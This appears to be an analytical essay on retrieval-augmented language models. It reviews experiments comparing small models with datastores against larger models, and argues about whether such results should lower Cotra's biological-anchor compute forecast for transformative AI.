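Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, uses an invented example to show that retrieval can improve a small model's perplexity more than a large model's without correcting the small model's answer. A question has two possible answers. Retrieval raises the probability of the right answer from 0.35 to 0.45 in the small model and from 0.49 to 0.55 in the large one. Perplexity improves by 0.63 in the small model and by 0.22 in the large one. Each model picks the answer it finds more probable, so with retrieval the large model becomes right while the small one is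 still wrong.

Accuracy is the more relevant measure for deciding whether a small model can replace a large one, because users get an answer and not a probability. In this experiment, retrieval widened the accuracy gap between small and large models.

Retrieval also made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. It occasionally found a useful fact, such as the number of pints in a gallon, but most problems already included all the facts needed to solve them. Results also barely changed on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, which depends on following the whole passage. Both are close to pure tests of reasoning and language use, and retrieval was almost no substitute for parameters on either.

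Putting the correct answer into the search query, which no real user could do, improved results on factual questions but still helped little on GSM8K and LAMBADA. A better search program would therefore probably not have helped much on those two benchmarks either.

However, Fang and colleagues report that retrieval significantly improved results on Math-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. The gains remained after they removed test material from the datastore. Harder problems may depend more on knowing a theorem or method, which a passage can supply. The datastore may also have contained similar problems with worked solutions, which such filtering can miss. Retrieval can help with mathematics, but we can't tell from this result alone how much of the gain came from help with reasoning.

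### Small models with the answer in front of them

A datastore can replace facts stored in a model's weights only if the model can extract those facts from retrieved text. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested this with 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several pieces of information.

Each model first answered without retrieval, which separated the questions it could already answer from those it could not. It then answered with passages from an ordinary search, and a third time with a passage Pandey chose because it contained the words of the correct answer. Such a passage existed for 756 of the questions. Four models, with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters, took all these tests. A fifth model, with 8 billion parameters, answered only 200 questions and was not tested with the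 chosen passages.

| | 360 million | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New questions answered correctly** | | | | |
| With ordinary search | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| With a passage containing the answer | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| **Earlier correct answers lost** | | | | |
| With ordinary search | 100% | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| With a passage containing the answer | 100% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |

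Even with the answer in front of them, the models failed on at least 85% of the questions they had not been able to answer before. They also lost many answers they had previously got right. (The losses for the smallest model mean little, because it had answered only 11 questions correctly in the first place.)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, these percentages come to about 90 answers gained and 58 lost with the chosen passages. With ordinary search, it gained about 49 and lost about 72, so it did better without retrieval. The 8-billion-parameter model also did worse with retrieval, falling from 24% correct to between 16.5% and 17.5%.

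The instructions did not seem to be the main problem. When Pandey told the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5%, almost the same as when it had to base its answer on them. Without any passages, it scored 19.5%.

The models were probably more capable than these scores indicate. The scoring required an exact match, so a model got no credit for correctly saying that the Eiffel Tower went up between 1887 and 1889 when the expected answer was "1889". More lenient scoring would raise the best result from 14.6% to about 21%. It would presumably also restore some of the lost answers, because a model given a passage may state the same answer in a longer sentence. The four smaller models also ran with each parameter compressed to 4 bits, which may have lowered their scores.

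A more serious problem is how Pandey chose the passages. They came from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia and only had to contain the text of the answer. For a question about the Eiffel Tower whose answer is "1889", a passage containing that number would count as a match, though it may have nothing to do with the tower. The sample contained a match for 76% of the questions, but the best search method found one among its first 20 results for only 38% of the Natural Questions and 31% of the HotpotQA ones. Many of the matches it missed were probably unrelated to the question.

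That would explain some of the failures. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in 24% of its failures, for example by replying that the passage didn't contain the information, and sometimes it may have been right. Pandey acknowledges that some matches could be accidental and found that removing the worst-scoring 15% of passages changed the results by at most one percentage point. But if much more than 15% of the matches were accidental, this check would have left most of them in.

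The exact failure rate is therefore unreliable. The trend with size is better evidence, since every model received the same passages and the larger ones used them more successfully. Pandey guesses that answering more than half of the new questions may take more than 7 billion parameters. That might hold for models with no special training, but training can also help. Atlas answered far more questions correctly with 11 billion parameters after its developers trained it to use retrieved documents.

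### Small models that came close to larger ones

Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* that training made a large difference. They built an assistant that answers research questions by searching 165,000 scientific papers, and tested it on 108 questions that require information from several papers. Other language models graded the answers from 1 to 5 for organisation, relevance and coverage.

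With retrieval, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.72 and one with 8 billion scored 4.04. Further training on scholarly tasks raised the smaller model's score to 4.00, but its citation accuracy, measured by combining missed and wrong citations, rose only from about 18% to 20%. Another version of the training raised citation accuracy almost to the larger model's 25%, with a slightly lower score of 3.98.

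These models are modest, so the result is far from matching a frontier system. Both untrained models got higher grades without retrieval, 4.19 and 4.32, although they could not cite any papers without it. The graders may have rewarded fluent answers whether or not they were true. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long prompts full of passages make writing harder for small models. Retrieval supplied sources that a reader can check, which the parameters could not, but it did not improve the answers in the graders' view.

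The test with PubMedQA, which asks biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, separates facts from reasoning more clearly. Without passages, the smaller untrained model scored 64.4% and the larger one 64.8%. When both received the right passages from the relevant paper, the smaller model scored 62.4% and the larger one 75.6%. The larger model seems to have stored little more of the relevant knowledge, but it was much better at drawing conclusions from the evidence.

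The extra training didn't close this gap, as the fully retrained small model that Kelber and colleagues tested got 62.8%. Bad passages also hurt the larger model. When the evidence had to be retrieved from a collection that was mostly computer science and physics, the larger model's score fell to 45.9% and the smaller model's to 49.1%.

*Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for a small model. The researchers used 989 pages about medical conditions from the website of Britain's National Health Service. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,000 descriptions of imaginary patients, some of whom exaggerated their symptoms or played them down. The models had to name the condition and choose between self-care, an urgent appointment and the emergency department.

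The researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, work through 2,000 other cases, then trained much smaller models on what it wrote. The table gives some of the results. For each patient, models with retrieval received summaries of five pages.

| Model | Parameters | Retrieval | Correct condition | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on R1's reasoning | 1.5 billion | yes | 53% | 47% |
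| Trained on R1's reasoning | 3 billion | yes | 56% | 48% |
| Trained on R1's reasoning | 32 billion | yes | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, no extra training | 32 billion | yes | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5, no extra training | 32 billion | no | 38% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | yes | 56% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | no | 44% | 53% |

Given five retrieved pages, a model with 1.5 billion parameters named the condition more often than DeepSeek-R1 did without them. When both had the pages, the smaller model came within three percentage points of DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 450 times as many parameters. On this part of the task, retrieval replaced a great deal of stored medical knowledge.

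Retrieval helped much less with choosing what to do next. It improved Qwen's score by four points and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Judging how serious a patient's symptoms are seems to depend less on facts found in a retrieved page.

The near-tie on conditions may also have arisen because the test is bad at telling strong models from weak ones. Every model in the table that used retrieval scored between 53% and 56%. The right page was among the five retrieved for only 76% of the patients, which limited every model in the same way, and some descriptions were deliberately misleading. The patients were invented, and each answer was one of about a thousand conditions on well-organised pages.

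The small models also depended on the large one, because they learned to reason about such cases from its examples. Chan and colleagues found that much of the improvement in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters came from this training, while most of the improvement in the 32-billion-parameter model came from retrieval alone. That agrees with Pandey's trend. A larger model can often use a retrieved passage without the special training that a small one needs.

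But learning to reason about one kind of document is easier than learning to reason in general. In a separate experiment without retrieval, Chan and colleagues trained Qwen models on examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and tested them on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The training clearly helped only the models with at least 14 billion parameters. It made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse, even though that size had been nearly enough for matching symptoms to NHS pages.

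### What a fair comparison has to count

Comparing Atlas, which had a datastore, with PaLM, which did not, tests whether a small model with extra text can match a large model without it. Chan and colleagues mostly gave large and small models the same pages, which tests whether size still matters when both can look things up. Either result could be useful to someone choosing a system, but a small model's win in the first kind of comparison may only show that it had access to text the other model lacked.

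In a review of ways of using compute, including retrieval, Emadi separates three possible reasons for a gain from retrieval. The datastore may contain information the model never saw, it may give the model better access to information it did see, or the model may do better because it uses more computation on each question. Researchers can test the first explanation by comparing seen and unseen text, as Singh and colleagues did. To test the third, they need to vary the amount of text the model processes independently of how useful that text is.

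Fang and colleagues, for example, raised the MMLU score of a public 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 10 percentage points using retrieval and extra computation to work through the passages. Because they used both, the gain can't all be credited to the stored text.

A fair test also can't give a system information that it won't have in use. Testing a model on a passage chosen because it contains the correct answer shows whether the model can read, but it is a poor way to estimate how well the model will answer real questions. The PubMedQA scores with the right passages therefore can't predict how well a complete assistant would do.

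Retrieval also needs a search model and the compute to run it. Both are part of the system, but the language model's parameter count includes neither. Singh and colleagues report this compute in unusual detail. To turn text into search keys, they used a model with 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest model they were testing. For the 30-million-parameter model, building the keys took about 12 times as much compute as training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it took about a quarter as much. A search model can be much smaller than theirs, and the one that Chan and colleagues used has 109 million parameters.

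The retrieval system also has to store its index and text. For 20 billion tokens, the index takes about 4 gigabytes and the text up to 80. The parameters of the 3-billion-parameter model take about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Disk space is much cheaper than the fast memory that a model's parameters need, but counting only the parameters understates the system's size.

Reading the retrieved passages may be the largest easily overlooked use of compute. Five passages of 900 tokens fill the 4,096-token input of these models. Processing them takes the 3-billion-parameter model about 2.8e13 FLOP, and turning a typical 128-token question into a search key takes another 2e12. Without retrieval, the same model could read the question for about 8e11 FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Retrieval therefore multiplies the computation before the first word of the answer by about 40, which is about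 what a 120-billion-parameter model would need to read the question alone. The ratio is lower for long answers, because the model reads the passages only once.

Whether this matters depends on how often people use the system. The extra reading for a million questions would take 2.2% as much compute as training the 3-billion-parameter model, so it would equal the whole training run after about 45 million questions. Emadi gives a made-up example in money. A large model costs 5,000 units to develop and 0.04 per question, while an equally good retrieval system costs 1,600 and 0.09. The retrieval system is cheaper overall until 68,000 questions.

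None of the experiments show how small a model could be if its developers planned for a datastore from the start. All the models had learned facts from ordinary text before they were tested with retrieval, so some of their parameters stored information that the datastore could have supplied. Singh and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which text a model should learn from and which it should only look up. A model trained that way might need fewer parameters for the same reasoning, unless learning facts is part of how models learn to reason.

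## Whether the retrieval results lower the biological anchor

When DeepMind published RETRO, somebody in a forum discussion remarked that it damaged the already shaky comparison between synapses and parameters, because a model had matched GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. If that is right, Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model may be too high. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in print, so this version is a reconstruction from pieces that different people have defended:

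1. A small language model with a datastore matches one about 25 times larger.
2. So most of the larger model's parameters held facts that a developer can keep outside the model.
3. Many of the brain's synapses also hold facts.
4. So human-level AI needs far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.
5. So training it will take less compute than the biological anchor implies.

The forum post *A Technique of Pure Reason* makes the second claim almost explicitly. It reports a common belief that most of a language model's parameters store facts, and predicts that retrieval and other tools will take over that function. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes defends something close to the fourth claim, but he bases it on how little information brains store for their size, not on RETRO.

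### What a factor of 25 can show

RETRO matched GPT-3 at predicting text, and Atlas beat a much larger model on factual questions, but retrieval helped far less on tests of reasoning and language use. These results still matter for which jobs AI can do, because a lot of professional work consists of finding and using facts. But Cotra thinks a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and none of the retrieval experiments tested that.

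A bigger problem with the step from the match to "most parameters held facts" is that small models catch up with large ones for many reasons. Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that GPT-3 got about 44% on the MMLU exams, while a later Gemma model from Google gets about 65% with 3 billion parameters, 58 times fewer than GPT-3. By the reasoning of this step, over 98% of GPT-3's parameters must have held things that a developer could move to a datastore, but Gemma's score came from better training, not from a datastore.

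Ratios of parameters also make modest gains look enormous. In the web-text results of Borgeaud and colleagues, doubling the size of an ordinary model cut its loss by about 4%, while RETRO's datastore cut the largest model's loss by about 15%. At 4% per doubling, a 15% cut takes four doublings, so adding the datastore lowered the loss as much as making the model 16 times larger would have. Any other change that cut the loss by 15% would have matched the same increase in size, whether or not it had anything to do with facts.

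The ratio therefore shows how much bigger an ordinary model would have to be to get the same score, but not what the extra parameters would be doing.

### How much of a brain-sized model could be facts

Suppose a developer could move every fact out of a system and leave the rest unchanged. The saving would depend on the share of the system that had held facts:

reduction in size = 1 ÷ (1 − share that held facts)

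If facts take up 50% of the system, the factor is 2, and if they take up 90%, it is 10. For a factor of 25, they would have to take up 96%.

No one has measured what share of the brain's synapses hold facts. Byrnes guesses that at least about 10% of the cortex mainly stores the kind of information found in a language model. If the share is 10%, removing all of it shrinks the system by a factor of 1.1. The share could be higher, since other areas surely store facts too, such as what your neighbour looks like or the way to the station. But those areas also handle vision and navigation, and it would be surprising if only 4% of the synapses were enough for that and everything else the brain does.

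A discussion of *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* raises the same puzzle as Hinton's comparison, that language models remember far more raw facts than a person although the brain has far more storage capacity. If this is because most synapses do something other than store facts, a datastore can't replace them. If Byrnes is right that the brain stores its facts very wastefully, a machine could save nearly all of that space by storing them more compactly, without a datastore. The fourth claim would then probably be true, but not because of RETRO.

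The defender has a good reply that doesn't depend on claims about brains. Cotra didn't derive her estimate of 3e14 parameters by counting synapses, so the argument only requires that a machine of that size would use most of its parameters to store facts.

We can check this roughly by estimating the number of parameters needed to memorise RETRO's entire datastore word for word. The datastore holds 1.75 trillion tokens, or about 7e12 bytes at four bytes each. DeepMind's ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.78 bits per byte on web text, so such a model would have to memorise about 5.5e12 bits that it can't predict. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes 2.7 trillion parameters, which is less than 1% of 3e14.

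Two bits per parameter is optimistic. With fewer exposures to each fact and a lot of junk in the training text, the rate was about 0.05 bits. At that rate, the datastore would need 1.1e14 parameters, a little over a third of Cotra's model, and moving it outside would shrink the model by a factor of 1.6. This crude calculation leaves out everything that isn't text, such as images and sound. Still, it suggests that a factor of 25 measured on models with a few billion parameters won't carry over to one with hundreds of trillions, which, unlike the small models, wouldn't be short of room for facts.

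The experiments can't settle whether retrieval lowers the anchor, because the extrapolation is so long. Cutting Cotra's model 25-fold leaves 1.2e13 parameters, 1,600 times as many as in the largest RETRO model DeepMind built. Borgeaud and colleagues found that the gain from retrieval stayed constant as their models grew. Under the formula Singh and colleagues fitted for Natural Questions, the reduction in loss from retrieval would shrink more than 80-fold over that increase in size, if the number of training tokens per parameter stayed the same. But larger models gained more in correct answers, so even among models of at most 3 billion parameters, whether the gain grows or shrinks with size depends on what you measure.

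### A reader with a library and no memory

So far "facts" has meant whatever a datastore can supply. Imagine a woman who reads well and reasons carefully but has no memory for facts, working in a complete library with a perfect index. The library fully makes up for her lack of memory. If you ask her how old Edmund Barton was when he took office, she looks up his date of birth and the date he took office, subtracts, and gets the right answer.

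The reader might next be asked about a patient with a cough, sore eyes and painful lumps on the shins. One possibility is sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease covered in plenty of the library's books. A doctor who has come across the disease thinks of it quickly and checks a page or two. The reader can search for each symptom, but thousands of pages mention coughs, and she doesn't know which combinations are unusual. She may eventually find the answer, but she will have to read far more than the doctor does. For a language model, that extra reading adds to the compute needed to run it.

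If she loses more of her memory, it becomes unclear what is left. She can't read a page about inflammation unless she knows what the word means, and knowing what a word means is hard to separate from knowing facts about the thing. If she has to look up every word, she will also have to look up the words in the definitions. She also can't get some things by reading, such as skill at chess. She could read every chess book in the building and still lose to a child who has played for a year.

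A library can therefore replace some knowledge, such as dates, doses and the text of a statute. It is much worse at replacing vocabulary, a sense of what is relevant, or skill that comes from practice. The strength of the argument from RETRO depends on the share of parameters that store facts that could be looked up instead.

Some AI researchers think that share is large and want to build something like this reader. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that models are so big because developers make them memorise the internet. He later proposed a "cognitive core", which *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* describes as a model with a few billion parameters that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for capability. If somebody built one that reasoned as well as the best large models, the second step of the argument would look much stronger.

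Goedecke likes the idea but doubts that it will fully work. People learn a reasoning technique from concrete examples and can apply it more generally only after a lot of practice, so a model that lost the examples might lose the technique too. He also cites research by Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model had recognisable patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad concepts like these and they don't fit into a small model, a library won't make up for their absence.

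Even if a trained model doesn't need memorised facts, it may have needed them to learn to reason. Karpathy says that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training text, and concludes that models have to get larger before they can get smaller. *A Technique of Pure Reason* also says that nobody knows how to train a capable model without training it to memorise. The usual workaround is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, as Chan and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1.

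Cotra estimates the compute needed to train the first transformative model. If the only way to get a small reasoner is to train a huge model and then distil it, that estimate has to include training the huge model, and the biological anchor hardly changes. The small model would mainly reduce the compute needed to run AI.

A developer might get around this by supplying the facts alongside the training text and not rewarding the model for memorising them, so that it has to learn how to look things up and use what it finds. *Separation of knowledge and reasoning* suggests testing models in imagined worlds with made-up facts, which would be a cleaner way to find out how much of a model is skill. In our library, that would mean replacing every book with one about a country that doesn't exist. A well-read visitor would then have no advantage in facts over the woman who remembers nothing. If a small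 model kept up with one 25 times larger on such a test, that would be much better evidence for the argument than RETRO's results.

### Books, disks and dormant memories

People also look things up. One reply to the forum remark about RETRO was that a person with Google is also far better at predicting the next word of a website than a person without it, so the result may not weaken the comparison with synapses. Singh and colleagues similarly observe in passing that people tend to learn abstract reasoning skills themselves and rely on books, search engines and notes for facts.

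This is a strong reply if human-level means doing what professionals do. Somebody who reviews a paper for *Nature* has a week and a library. A machine with a datastore that did equally well would have matched a person with 1e14 synapses and a datastore, so there would be no reason to lower the compute estimate because the machine has one. The defender can answer that brains reached their present size long before anyone could write, so they needed room for everything our ancestors had to remember. A machine that has always had a library could do without that room. That's plausible, but the reduction is then limited by the share of the brain that was room for facts, which nobody has measured.

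Another objection is that the datastore is also memory. RETRO's index takes up 93 terabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If we count bytes rather than parameters, RETRO needed over 260 times as much memory as GPT-3 to do the same job.

The defender has the stronger argument here. For each chunk of 64 tokens, RETRO normally read two passages of 128 tokens, or about one seven-billionth of its datastore, whereas GPT-3 uses all of its parameters for every token. Disk space is cheap, and training compute depends on how much a system processes rather than how much it stores.

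But the same point works against the argument when applied to the brain. Byrnes thinks the vast majority of a person's memories are dormant at any moment, and Carlsmith estimates the brain's FLOP/s by counting spikes, so a synapse that rarely receives a spike adds almost nothing to the estimate. As a made-up example, suppose 90% of synapses store facts but receive only 10% of the spikes. Removing them would cut the synapse count by 90% but the FLOP/s by only 10%. If storing facts takes as little compute in the brain as it does in RETRO, removing them saves hardly any compute.

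### From fewer parameters to years

Cotra's anchor starts from FLOP/s, so a smaller parameter count doesn't automatically lower it. In her formula for training compute, only the number of data points depends on the parameter count.

If a datastore cuts the parameters 25-fold but the model still runs on 1e16 FLOP per second, the data requirement and the training compute both fall by a factor of 25^0.8, or about 13. If running compute also falls 25-fold, training compute falls by a factor of about 330. In many later scaling laws, data grows in direct proportion to parameters, which would make the combined reduction 25 × 25, or 625.

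To convert a saving into time, we can ask how long effective compute takes to grow by the same factor:

years saved = log(reduction in training compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The table uses the two growth rates from Astral Codex Ten, 3.6 for what Cotra expected and 10.7 for what happened.

| Assumption | Reduction in training compute | Years at 3.6 | Years at 10.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times fewer parameters, same running compute | 13 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
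| 25 times fewer parameters, 25 times less running compute | 330 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| The same, with data in proportion to parameters | 625 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| The saving claimed in DeepMind's report on Gopher | 10 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 times fewer parameters, 4 times less running compute | 12 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| The saving Fang and colleagues measured on MMLU | 5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The figures of 330 and 625 are the least trustworthy because they depend on the assumption that a smaller model needs less training data. RETRO didn't show that, since it was trained on more tokens than GPT-3, and most of the tenfold saving did not come from its datastore. The last two rows deserve the most weight. The factor of 4 comes from NVIDIA's more careful comparisons. The factor of 5 needs the least conversion because Fang and colleagues compared retrieval with training compute directly, and on exams instead of text prediction.

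The compute needed to run the model may also fall by less than the parameter count, because the model has to read what it retrieves. Atlas had 49 times fewer parameters than PaLM but may have needed only 2.5 times less compute to run. Cannell says in a comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that efficient circuits are never compact. If he is right, a small model could even need more compute to run than a large, sparse one.

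Cotra saw that compute and parameters were only loosely linked. She mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, which did a vast amount of computation with few learned parameters, and Google's GShard, a network that uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time. Her assumptions allow anything from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and at her central values the ratio is about 33. Cutting the parameters 25-fold while keeping the running compute the same raises it to about 830, which is still within her range. The first row of the table is therefore a case she had already allowed for, near the top of that range, rather than a correction to her model.

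On its own, such a cut would affect only her three neural network anchors, which have 65% of the weight, because the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors don't use this parameter count. Even a 330-fold reduction is small compared with her uncertainty about the horizon, which spreads the medians of those three anchors over a factor of ten million.

### Whether one idea could save that much

The forum discussion in which somebody brought up synapses was mostly about whether DeepMind's claimed saving of more than ten times in training compute was surprisingly large for one idea. Christiano had recently told Yudkowsky that he would be surprised if a clever innovation a few years in the future helped more than spending four times as much on compute. A commenter asked whether DeepMind's result was already a bigger jump than Christiano would have thought plausible.

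Christiano said he wasn't surprised, since looking up relevant text and giving it to the model obviously helps it predict text, and he thought DeepMind had done this very well. But he expected the effect on useful tasks to be much smaller than the effect on loss, because anyone who builds a real application already finds a way to give the model the information it needs. After another commenter pointed out that much of the gain seemed to come from nearly identical text in the datastore, he added that even a tenfold gain at predicting text would be "not nearly such a big deal" for those tasks.

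His general reason for expecting small jumps is economic. Once companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on running language models, they will also spend heavily on improving them, and somebody will already have found the easy improvements. He guessed that doubling a model's quality cost about $10 million at the time and would soon cost around $100 million. A lucky idea might still be worth a lot, but it would rarely be worth a factor of four.

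Others thought this depended on the task. One pointed to DeBERTaV3, a model with 400 million parameters that reads text in both directions. It scored 84.6% on CommonsenseQA, against 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 that was trained for the test and was over 400 times larger. Another cited an extrapolation for MATH, a set of competition problems, which implied that a model would need 1e35 parameters to get 40% of them right. No one would build a model that large, so reaching 40% would take better ideas that reduced the required size by many orders of magnitude. Models have since scored far above 40% with far fewer parameters.

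People also disagreed about what to compare the result with. One person saw a sudden jump, because DeepMind had trained Gopher within about a year of GPT-3. Another replied that a new result should be compared with the trend rather than the previous model, because if two laboratories train models at the same time and one turns out better, nobody calls that infinitely fast progress.

Christiano's scepticism about RETRO has held up well. The later estimates are about 4x for parameters and 5x for training compute, which is close to his threshold and well short of 10x or 25x. People who expected much bigger gains on hard problems were also right, but those gains didn't come from looking up facts.

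### Counting the same progress twice

Even if the saving from retrieval is real, it may not be a reason to change the forecast, because the forecast may already include it. If you expect cars to use 3% less fuel every year, you shouldn't also subtract the saving from a better engine, because better engines are part of how cars come to use less fuel.

Cotra's forecast already assumes that better algorithms will reduce the 2020 requirement every year. Retrieval on RETRO's scale is one of those better algorithms. Smaller retrieval systems existed in 2020, but the big networks she based her estimate on didn't use them. Lowering the 2020 requirement because of RETRO while keeping the whole yearly reduction would therefore count the gain from retrieval twice.

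This is easy to miss because the growth rate of 10.7 already includes a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. Anyone who subtracts retrieval separately has to take it out of that threefold improvement first. At that rate, algorithms improve about 240-fold in five years. A 330-fold reduction in compute from retrieval would exceed all the algorithmic progress from 2020 to 2025, which is another reason not to believe it. A fivefold reduction would equal about a year and a half of algorithmic progress.

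The answer is different for someone who still uses Cotra's original assumptions. She expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. At that rate, a fivefold saving in compute equals six years of progress and a tenfold saving nearly nine, so a single idea that saved that much in 2021 would have been a good reason to think the rate was too low. But the right correction is to raise the rate rather than lower the anchor, and forecasters have already done so.

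The defender can reply that the measured rate may leave retrieval out. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute needed to train a model to some standard, which doesn't account for a datastore attached later. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes puts tools among the changes that are important but that nobody can really express as a gain in efficiency. If retrieval belongs in that category, the threefold rate doesn't include it, and subtracting it separately is legitimate.

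Byrnes also thinks the usual rates are too high, partly because they include gains that forecasters already count elsewhere. In one example, a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back up to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but a forecaster who has already counted all the new chips at 60% would be counting the same gain twice. Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year.

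He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at about a 600th of the training cost. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, other optimisations for 2.5 and better training data for 8. He says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience of training language models, so the split is rough. But if it is about right, matching GPT-2 took 100 times less compute after seven years, without a datastore.

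That makes it hard to treat retrieval as a separate correction. Better data helps partly because the model wastes fewer parameters on junk, and a datastore helps partly because the model doesn't have to memorise all its training data. These savings overlap, so a model that already has one will gain less from the other. Singh and colleagues' finding that more training reduced the gain in perplexity fits this. A fivefold saving on its own would be worth 1.3 years, or 0.7 at the faster rate, but because of the overlap, even a forecaster whose growth rate leaves retrieval out shouldn't subtract the full amount.
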